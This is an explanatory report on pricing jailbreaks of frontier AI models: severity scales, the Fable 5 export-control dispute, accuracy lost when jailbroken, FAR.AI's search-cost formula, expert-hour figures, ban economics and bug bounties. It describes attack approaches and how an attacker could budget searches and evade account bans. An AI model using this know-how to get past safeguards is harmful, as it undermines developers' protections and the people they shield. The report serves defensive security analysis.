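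The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. For example, they may raise it if a jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

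If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. Unreliable output lowers the gain, because an attacker who has to sort good answers from bad ones is still supplying the expertise.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. Two of its hypothetical examples are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that led a model to it counts as more severe. In a third example, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level falls to CJS-0.

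The total score is less useful for predicting custom attacks because it combines the value of a jailbreak with the effort needed to develop it. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability, which lowers its severity, even though this is the kind that a custom attacker has to develop. A jailbreak already on a public forum gets full marks for discoverability, although nobody needs to develop it. A defender who wants to estimate target value should therefore use the first two axes and estimate the attacker's effort separately. Value also depends on the attacker's skill. Anthropic's top score for capability gain requires output that helps experts or matches their work, but a novice has less skill to begin with and may gain from a jailbreak that an expert would ignore.

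*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a different set of axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's capability gain and discoverability. Depth, which has no direct equivalent, describes whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or an extended task that an agent carries out by itself. A jailbreak that lasts for only one reply may be worth very little to an attacker who wants a model to run an entire intrusion.

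### The Fable 5 export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5 went on general release with much stricter filters. An attacker who fully bypassed those filters would have gained a capability that was not available elsewhere.

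Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the matter with US officials and raised broader concerns about what frontier models can do.

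On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. CNAS called this the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic complied but objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

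The government saw the matter differently. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* summarises its worry that if people can jailbreak a frontier model into helping with cyberattacks, hostile actors could get that help. The administration said that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS recounts that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

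Officials reportedly thought export controls were the fastest way to limit misuse in the meantime, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. In effect, its tests checked whether an attacker could get the same outputs from other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these results are right, the reported outputs had a target value of about zero, and the jailbreak would probably rate CJS-0 on the draft scale.

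Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this result, and its post does not give the number of attempts each model needed. Those numbers matter because a fair comparison gives the weaker model the same information and as many tries as a real attacker would have. A model directed to the faulty part of a program has a much easier job than one that has to search all of it. On June 26, CNAS still described the severity as contested. It recommended that two US agencies set up a standing process to reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on models from across the industry, so the developer would no longer be the one making this comparison.

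The two sides were also partly valuing different things. Anthropic's comparison concerned what the jailbreak had produced so far, while the government also had reason to worry about what it might lead to. If a jailbreak that opened up everything Mythos 5 can do were worth $10 million to a criminal group, and the reported technique had a 2% chance of leading to one, the group might pay up to $200,000 for the technique, even though the outputs in the report were worthless. Only further attacks on Fable 5 itself, not tests on weaker models, can establish the actual probability.

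The evidence on how hard Fable 5 was to jailbreak was mixed. CNAS cites Anthropic's own documentation, which records that AISI's testers developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. But Anthropic also reported that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, and none had appeared by June 30. A temporary restriction was therefore easier to defend on June 12 than it would have been after two weeks of testing, although shutting off the whole model was a disruptive way to gain that time.

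Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more of ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the classifier targets the reported prompt and leaves Fable 5's abilities unchanged. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. The classifier therefore took little away from attackers, except perhaps a starting point for a more serious jailbreak.

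The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic and the Commerce Department had reached an agreement after weeks of negotiation. Anthropic said that researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### What a jailbreak does to the model's abilities

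Even a successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a worse model. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much worse. It is hard to judge the quality of bomb-making instructions, so they made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, got past the refusals with eight known jailbreaks, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

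jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

"The Jailbreak Tax" measured how much accuracy models lost when jailbroken, counting only the questions they answered so that refusals did not inflate the loss. The worst jailbreak cut accuracy in maths by up to 92%, while others barely reduced it. Larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, which suggested that attackers would not avoid the loss by using better models.

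Results from newer models weaken that conclusion. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five biology benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers rather than academic papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a cipher, and stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. These results do not necessarily contradict the earlier ones, since Nikolić and colleagues compared model sizes within one generation of Llama and used mostly different attacks.

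With a jailbreak tax of *t*, the target value becomes

*V* = (1 − *t*) × *G* − *S*

The tax applies to everything the model can do, but the attacker gains only the model's lead over free alternatives, so even a small tax can remove much of the value. Suppose a frontier model completes 90 of 100 tasks that an attacker cares about and a free open-weight model completes 75, a lead of 15 tasks. A tax of 33.1% would leave the jailbroken model completing about 60, fewer than the open-weight model. At 7.7% it would complete about 83 and lead by 8, and at 2% it would complete about 88 and lead by 13.

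In the Anthropic study, jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5 on one benchmark and above it on another. Opus 4.5, released about ten weeks earlier, stands in here for a substitute that answers freely. On a benchmark about cloning DNA, the average jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's score from 97.0% to 73.2%. Opus 4.5 scored 75.8%, so an attacker would have done slightly better with the older model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Opus 4.6 fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, which cut its lead over Opus 4.5, at 83.3%, from nine points to four.

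Averages probably understate how much of a model's capability a determined attacker can keep. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters, so the capability lost by using them matters little in practice. The strongest, an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded the filters in 92% to 100% of tests and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. An attacker willing to pay for a custom jailbreak would presumably want one like that.

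Long tasks may be different. When Zhu and colleagues tried nine jailbreaks on an agent doing biology research, the agent's score fell by an average of 40%. They call this result preliminary, partly because they had adapted the jailbreaks themselves and a more sophisticated attacker might lose less performance. The benchmarks also used harmless questions as a proxy, and all the models came from one developer.

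A defender estimating a frontier model's value to attackers should assume that the jailbreak tax, the capability a model loses when jailbroken, is close to zero for question answering. Some discount for agent tasks seems reasonable, but the defender shouldn't rely on it. If the tax keeps shrinking as models improve, jailbreaks of the best models will become more valuable even if those models' lead over open-weight models stays the same.

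### Common errors

Developers often value a system by what it cost to build or what it earns, which can overstate its worth to an attacker, who can seldom collect either. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets no share of its subscription revenue. A rival who steals a model's weights gains something closer to the developer's valuation, because the theft could save the rival the cost of building a similar model. These measures can also understate a system's worth to an attacker. An internal tool that took an afternoon to build may hold the password to a payment system.

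Another common mistake is to judge a system's value to an attacker by its number of users. In its objection to the export controls, Anthropic pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. That number is relevant to the harm done by withdrawing the model, but it is little help in estimating what a jailbreak is worth, because a jailbreak does not give access to other users' accounts. An agent with a dozen users and permission to make large transfers could be a far better target than a free chatbot with millions. The number of users matters more when the attacker wants influence, or when one break-in exposes everyone's stored conversations.

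The Fable 5 tests suggest that people who ignore substitutes will overestimate the value of many jailbreaks. But they can also underestimate a jailbreak's value by subtracting too much for substitutes. CAISI, the US government centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, yet still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. A substitute that can do nine steps of a ten-step attack may be worth little to someone who cannot do the tenth. The subtraction should also be smaller for attackers who lack the hardware or skill to run a large open-weight model.

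Any estimate also needs a date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a hacking capability that is advanced today may become commonplace, which makes fixed thresholds hard to set. An estimate that used the best open-weight model of October 2026 as the substitute went out of date on November 4, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

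## Measuring what a custom jailbreak costs

For most attacks, a defender can only guess at the attack cost, *C*. It is easier to measure for jailbreaks, because testers can attack a model themselves and record the resources they use. They have measured it in money (usually the fees for sending requests to the model), hours of expert work, and computing operations.

Each unit of cost leaves something out. Fees exclude wages and the cost of building tools. Hours don't account for skill, and a specialist may do in a morning what a beginner never manages. Counts of computing operations exclude human labour.

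The result also depends on how testers define success. A prompt that works once by luck barely helps someone who needs hundreds of answers, so testers mostly look for a **universal jailbreak**, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. They use different thresholds for "most", so their figures are hard to compare.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which estimates what it costs to jailbreak four leading models. The team started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 reinforce it, 17 change its form, and six are scripted follow-up messages. They fit together in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one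 experienced tester assembled by hand.

The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of them ask for technical information with hardly any harmless use, and the other half state a harmful aim openly. Sending every request with every combination to four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the team filtered the combinations in three stages:

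1. Each combination faced eight requests per domain and advanced in any domain where it worked on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and had to succeed on at least 12.
3. Those that remained faced all 72. A combination that worked on at least 54 of them, or 75%, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 hand-built combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
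|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The $58 and $278 are simple averages of spending per universal jailbreak found. They imply that the random search cost roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the hand-built combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, and on Gemini 46% were, compared with 1.8%. The hand-built and random combinations did best in much the same domains, so the tester seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than found new ones.

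FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain. The technical report doesn't support that, because it counts a jailbreak that is universal in only one domain, and the team found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models.

The biology result is also less certain than the others. FAR.AI used automated graders, and a human check of 600 answers found that they had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If they missed successes evenly at that rate, even a jailbreak that always worked would score 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses must have been uneven, because the hand-built set produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, but FAR.AI may still have failed to count a few on the newer models. Across all domains, the graders missed 23.6% of successes and counted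 2.3% of failures as successes, so FAR.AI's totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

### The cost formula

A simple average can mislead because an attacker may need only one jailbreak, not 63, and because those 63 may be variations on a few ideas. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what an attacker would spend if they tested combinations in random order and stopped at the first reliable one.

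The attacker first screens each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. A combination that works on only a fifth of requests has about a 6% chance of getting through. The attacker then tests the survivors on 103 requests, including the original eight. That sample is large enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one:

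[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6, rounded up to 103

If a share *s* of combinations passes the screen, the attacker sends an average of 8 + *s* × (103 − 8) requests per combination.

The team next estimates how many combinations the attacker has to go through. It gives each one a weight equal to its chance of surviving the screen multiplied by its chance of then passing the full test. Before calculating the second chance, the team marks down unreliable jailbreaks, counting a measured success rate of 50% or less as zero and only a rate of 90% or more as fully reliable. The weights add up to *W*, roughly the number of combinations in the pool that would pass. With *n* combinations in the pool, the attacker goes through *n* / *W* of them on average.

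That average assumes that the successes are unrelated. To correct for near-duplicates, the team measures the overlap between two combinations as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any block that every combination contains. The correction, *D*, is

*D* = (sum over all pairs of weight × weight × overlap) / (sum of squared weights)

where the pairs include each combination paired with itself, at an overlap of 1. For *m* equally good jailbreaks that all overlap by *ρ*, this simplifies to 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. If *c* is the fee for one request, the whole formula is

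expected cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*n* / *W*) × *D*

Suppose a request costs two cents, 200 of 1,000 combinations pass the screen, and 20 of those are certain to pass the full test. The attacker sends an average of 27 requests per combination, which costs 54 cents, and tries 50 combinations, for a total of $27. If the 20 successes overlap by 10%, *D* is 2.9 and the total rises to about $78. If all 20 are the same jailbreak, *D* is 20 and the total is $540, the same as if only one combination in 1,000 worked.

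With FAR.AI's data, the formula gives these costs:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

An attacker who skipped the screen would pay about five to eleven times as much. The choice of measure can also reverse the order of the domains. The announcement gives a simple average of $24 for cyber jailbreaks on Grok and calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, but under the formula cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where the team found any jailbreaks. Perhaps many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just passed the threshold.

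Grok was cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini under every screening rule the team tried, although the costs depended on the rule. Grok's median cost across the five domains ranged from $120 to $925, and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300.

When no combination works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so the team sets *W* to about 3 instead. If pools of this size contained three working jailbreaks on average, the chance of finding none would be *e*⁻³, or about 5%, so a tester who finds none can be 95% confident that the true average is lower. This gives a minimum cost of $14,200. Every model and domain without a success gets the same figure, including biology on Grok 4.5, so readers can't use it to tell whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to jailbreak. The minimum also depends on how much FAR.AI tested. Under the formula, trying twice as many combinations without success would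 roughly double it.

### What the dollar figure leaves out

The formula estimates the cost for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. It includes request fees but not the work of collecting 67 techniques, writing the software and building the graders. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without those tools, the figures are useful for comparing models but aren't absolute prices. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also points out that they aren't market prices. Bounties are better evidence of what someone would pay for a working jailbreak.

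The team also left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt. One example is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that got past Anthropic's filters in the jailbreak-tax tests. Timm and colleagues say that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models but cost far more per attack, which made them too expensive to run across the whole test set. An attacker with one valuable target only needs to run them against that target.

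The leaderboard is a better guide to mass attacks than to custom ones. A low figure means an attacker can succeed with recombined public techniques and has no reason to pay for a custom jailbreak. If the figure is high, those techniques fail, but we still don't know what a custom jailbreak would cost.

The team tested only chat, not agents, and did not check whether the answers were accurate. Some answers counted as successful could therefore be useless to an attacker, although jailbreaking appears to degrade the strongest models' answers only slightly.

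### Expert hours

Hours of expert work better reflect what a custom attacker has to pay for. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known attack. Getting past the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI considers a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests and extracts answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined.

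At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the expert labour for these jailbreaks would cost about $33 and $1,400. Even the larger sum is small for a criminal gang, but few people have the skill, and those who do may have better-paid work. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The same model can be hard to jailbreak for one purpose and easy for another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have concentrated their strongest defences on biology, partly because it is easier to block requests that have few legitimate uses. A defender worried about fraud should therefore not rely on a figure for biology.

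The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies by developer. Davies said that some companies' latest models took around 30 minutes and others about five hours. Open-weight models are usually quick to break, because removing their refusal training takes little effort.

Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". The published comparisons come from a single team and cover only a few models, which AISI does not name. The team has also improved. Davies said the testers came up with more sophisticated attacks every time developers strengthened their safeguards. A model that takes seven hours to jailbreak today may therefore be much better defended than one that took the same team seven hours two years ago.

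More recent results are in the same range. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes its safeguards as OpenAI's strongest set to date. The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Penligent, a security vendor, says that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours.

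FAR.AI, by contrast, found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had changed its safeguards between the two sets of tests, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The more important difference is probably that AISI's experts could adapt their attacks to each model, while FAR.AI's combinations were fixed. The pattern was similar for Fable 5, which AISI's testers jailbroke for single exchanges within hours. At $200 an hour, six hours of work costs $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,000 minimum. That minimum applies only to random search with FAR.AI's building blocks, and a skilled person may find a jailbreak for less.

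### Capability and resistance

AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097), although more capable models might be expected to resist better because they should be better at working out what a user is really after. AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much a developer invests in safeguards. The two versions of Grok fit that explanation. Grok 4.5 had no universal biology jailbreaks, while its predecessor had ten, but it had about as many as its predecessor or more in the other four domains.

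*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger relationship when language models were the attackers. The team removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models and used them to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker used up to four established methods and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

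The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and defined the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Their median curve is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

An attacker that scores 62% would succeed on about 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%, on 31% against an equally capable target, and on 9% against one that scores 80%.

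A curve relating target capability to vulnerability fitted the data closely (*R*² = 0.83), but only after the researchers excluded four early Llama models that were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted. The researchers suspect unusually heavy safety training was the reason, which supports AISI's point about investment.

The remaining disagreement is probably due to who was attacking. Panfilov's attackers were language models following set methods, while the competition data came from people, who can invent a new approach or reuse a trick that worked on another model. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them, but they fix the human attacker's MMLU-Pro score at 89.8% and assume that current attack methods remain representative. People who use AI tools will become more capable, so AISI's result seems the safer guide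 for custom attacks.

The capability-gap study is more useful for predicting how the cost of attacking an existing model changes over time. Open-weight models have recently taken about three months to match the general ability of the best closed models, so a company that keeps the same model in service for a year will probably face free attacker models more capable than its own. On the median curve, an attacker whose score improves from 62% to 80% would raise its success rate against an unchanged target that scores 80% from 9% to 31%.

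### Computing operations

Some jailbreak attempts take far more computing than others, but a simple count of attempts treats them all the same. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead. Running a model with *N* parameters (individual weights) on *L* tokens, or word fragments, takes roughly 2 × *N* × *L* operations. A model with seven billion parameters therefore needs about 3.5 trillion operations to write a 250-token reply. The paper's total includes the operations used by the target, any model that helps write the attack, and the model that judges the result. It reports the average number of operations used per request by the time half of the requests have succeeded.

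This unit doesn't change with the price or speed of the hardware, and it reveals differences that success rates don't show. The team attacked three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to seven billion parameters. An attack based on ready-made templates, which takes little computing, succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest model and 94% against the largest, and needed 2.8 times as much computing against the largest. An attack that searches for effective text using the model's internal calculations needed 20 times as much, but an attacker could use the templates instead.

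Extra safety training had uneven effects on Qwen3. The low-compute attack needed only slightly more computing against the safety-trained version than against the ordinary one. The laborious attack reached a 50% success rate against the safety-trained version but never against the ordinary one. On the safety-trained version, the computing needed varied about fivefold by type of harm, with harassment among the best protected and cybercrime among the least.

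The team also developed attacks on a very small open model and tried them on a larger one, as an attacker without access to the target's weights might do. The success rate levelled off at 15% of requests as the team used more computing. When success levels off like this, more computing alone does not produce a reliable jailbreak.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only open models with up to eight billion parameters, and none of their attacks adapted to particular defences. Computing is hardly an obstacle at that scale. Their most demanding runs took up to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes per request, which comes to five cents if the processor rents for $1 an hour. Outsiders usually don't know how many parameters closed commercial models have, so they can't calculate how many operations an attack uses. Counting operations is useful for comparing automated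 attacks on open models, but it is a poor way to measure the cost of a custom jailbreak when the main expense is an expert's time.

### Using a jailbreak without being banned

FAR.AI's dollars and AISI's hours both measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, but not the cost of using it. AISI lists detecting and banning malicious users as a separate kind of safeguard from blocking harmful answers. For an attacker who makes thousands of requests, the average cost is roughly

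cost per useful answer = (*q* + *b* × *a* + *d* × *F*) / *r*

where *q* is the fee for a request, *b* the chance that a request gets the account banned, *a* the cost of a new account, *d* the chance that the developer closes the jailbreak after any one request, *F* the cost of finding another, and *r* the share of requests that succeed.

Suppose a request costs five cents, a new account costs $30 and a new jailbreak costs $1,200. The jailbreak works on 75% of requests and lasts for an average of 1,000 requests. If the developer bans each account after an average of 50 requests, each useful answer costs about $2.50. If it bans them after five, each useful answer costs about $9.70, although the jailbreak is just as easy to find. These numbers are invented, and neither FAR.AI nor AISI measured how long an attacker's account would last.

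Bans matter most to high-volume users, such as criminal services that resell access to jailbroken models. Someone who needs only ten answers may finish before the first ban, and would spend nearly the whole budget on finding the jailbreak. For that attacker, development time is a reasonable measure of the total cost.

The search can also attract attention. In FAR.AI's random test, about one combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and the first stage used 40 harmful requests per combination. An attacker copying this procedure would send about 635 harmful requests before trying a combination that worked. If the provider banned accounts after 20 such requests, the search would use up about 32 accounts. At $30 each, the accounts would cost around $950, many times the $58 average.

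Mitchell reported a rise in underground account prices, so each ban also costs attackers more than it did before, even where jailbreaks are no harder to find.

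## Reading bounties and prize contests as prices

In a bug bounty, a developer offers money to outsiders who find and report a particular kind of flaw, and the outsiders decide whether the reward is worth their time. Prize contests work similarly, but have a closing date and often a ranking. By contrast, researchers who measure the cost of a jailbreak in a laboratory usually draw a salary whether or not they find one.

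If a reward goes unclaimed, the people who could have won it presumably expected the work to cost more than the reward was worth to them. If somebody claims it, the reward is a rough upper limit on what that person expected to spend, because the winner may also have wanted the reputation, enjoyed the work or misjudged how long it would take.

Neither result shows what a criminal or a state would pay. A developer sets a bounty by what the information is worth to itself, so it might offer $25,000 for a jailbreak whether a criminal group valued the jailbreak at $1,000 or $10 million.

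A reward can also be worth much less to an entrant than its face value. If only the first person to find the jailbreak gets the $25,000, and ten equally skilled people are considering entering, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. The reward is then worth $2,500 to each of them, or 12.5 hours of work at $200 an hour. It could go unclaimed even if any of them could find the jailbreak with two weeks of work, which would be worth $16,000 at that rate.

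### Rewards for jailbreaks

Anthropic has published the fullest results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an invitation-only bounty in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the company's filters. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

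In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a more usable version for a week. Four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 for an estimated 3,700 hours of work, or less than $15 an hour. A criminal gang would probably have to pay the same people far more, because they would get no public credit and might go to prison.

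In May 2025, Anthropic raised its top bounty reward to $25,000 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Before releasing Fable 5 in 2026, it ran another bounty, this time for jailbreaks that unlock hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and defines the term as a jailbreak that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that they found two jailbreaks for specific, simpler tasks in about 100,000 attempts. A separate private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks.

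OpenAI has concentrated on biology. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten biological and chemical test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that managed it with several prompts. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept these rewards but also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the test to five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000.

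OpenAI did not say at that point whether anyone had won the earlier rounds, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement covering everything they find. The company may have raised the reward because nobody had claimed it, because it wanted better testers, or because it had become more worried about biological misuse. Without the results, outsiders can't treat the $25,000 as either a minimum or a maximum cost.

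### Rewards for hijacking agents

Bounties for agents mostly cover prompt injection. Under OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, a hijacking qualifies only if it works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Quinn reported in Digit that rewards go up to $7,500. Google opened a reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. It pays up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for the most serious flaws, such as those that make a product take harmful actions in a user's account.

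Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs the largest contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran with AISI in spring 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 of them made an agent break its rules. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened a larger contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes.

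| Programme | What participants had to do | Reward | Participation and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first invitation-only round | Universal jailbreak of prototype filters | Up to $15,000 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours; none found |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Universal jailbreak of revised filters | Up to $20,000 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours; one found, $55,000 paid in all |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreak of unreleased filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to $25,000 | By invitation; no result announced with the programme |
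| OpenAI, July 2025 | One prompt for ten questions, ChatGPT agent | $25,000 | By invitation or application; findings under NDA |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | One prompt for ten questions, GPT-5 | $25,000 | By invitation or application; findings under NDA |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | One prompt for five questions, GPT-5.5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | By invitation or application; findings under NDA |
| OpenAI, July 2026 onward | Universal biology jailbreak, GPT-5.6 and later models | $50,000 | By application; participants sign an NDA |
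| Anthropic, before June 2026 | Cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | Not stated | Over 1,000 hours; none universal, two for specific tasks |
| Anthropic, HackerOne, mid-2026 onward | Cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | None | Open to anyone; no results at launch |
| OpenAI, March 2026 onward | Agent hijacking and other abuse | Up to $7,500 | Open to the public; no results at launch |
| Google, October 2025 onward | Harmful actions and data theft through AI products | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Open to the public; jailbreaks excluded |
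| Gray Swan and AISI, spring 2025 | Make any of 22 agents break its rules | $171,800 shared | 1.8 million attempts; over 60,000 succeeded |
| Gray Swan, October 2026 | Hijack agents through material they read | $300,000 shared | New scenarios weekly until November 2 |

### What the highest rewards follow

OpenAI pays the most for conventional software flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. The top reward is $50,000 for a biology jailbreak and less than $10,000 for hijacking an agent.

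The rewards would probably rank differently if they reflected what each attack is worth to attackers. The fraud gang in the earlier example valued a company's accounting agent at $65,000, nearly nine times OpenAI's maximum reward for a hijacking. Few criminals could make money from a pathogen, yet biology jailbreaks earn the highest jailbreak reward in the table. Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 earn nothing through the HackerOne programme, although Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to try to get past its safeguards.

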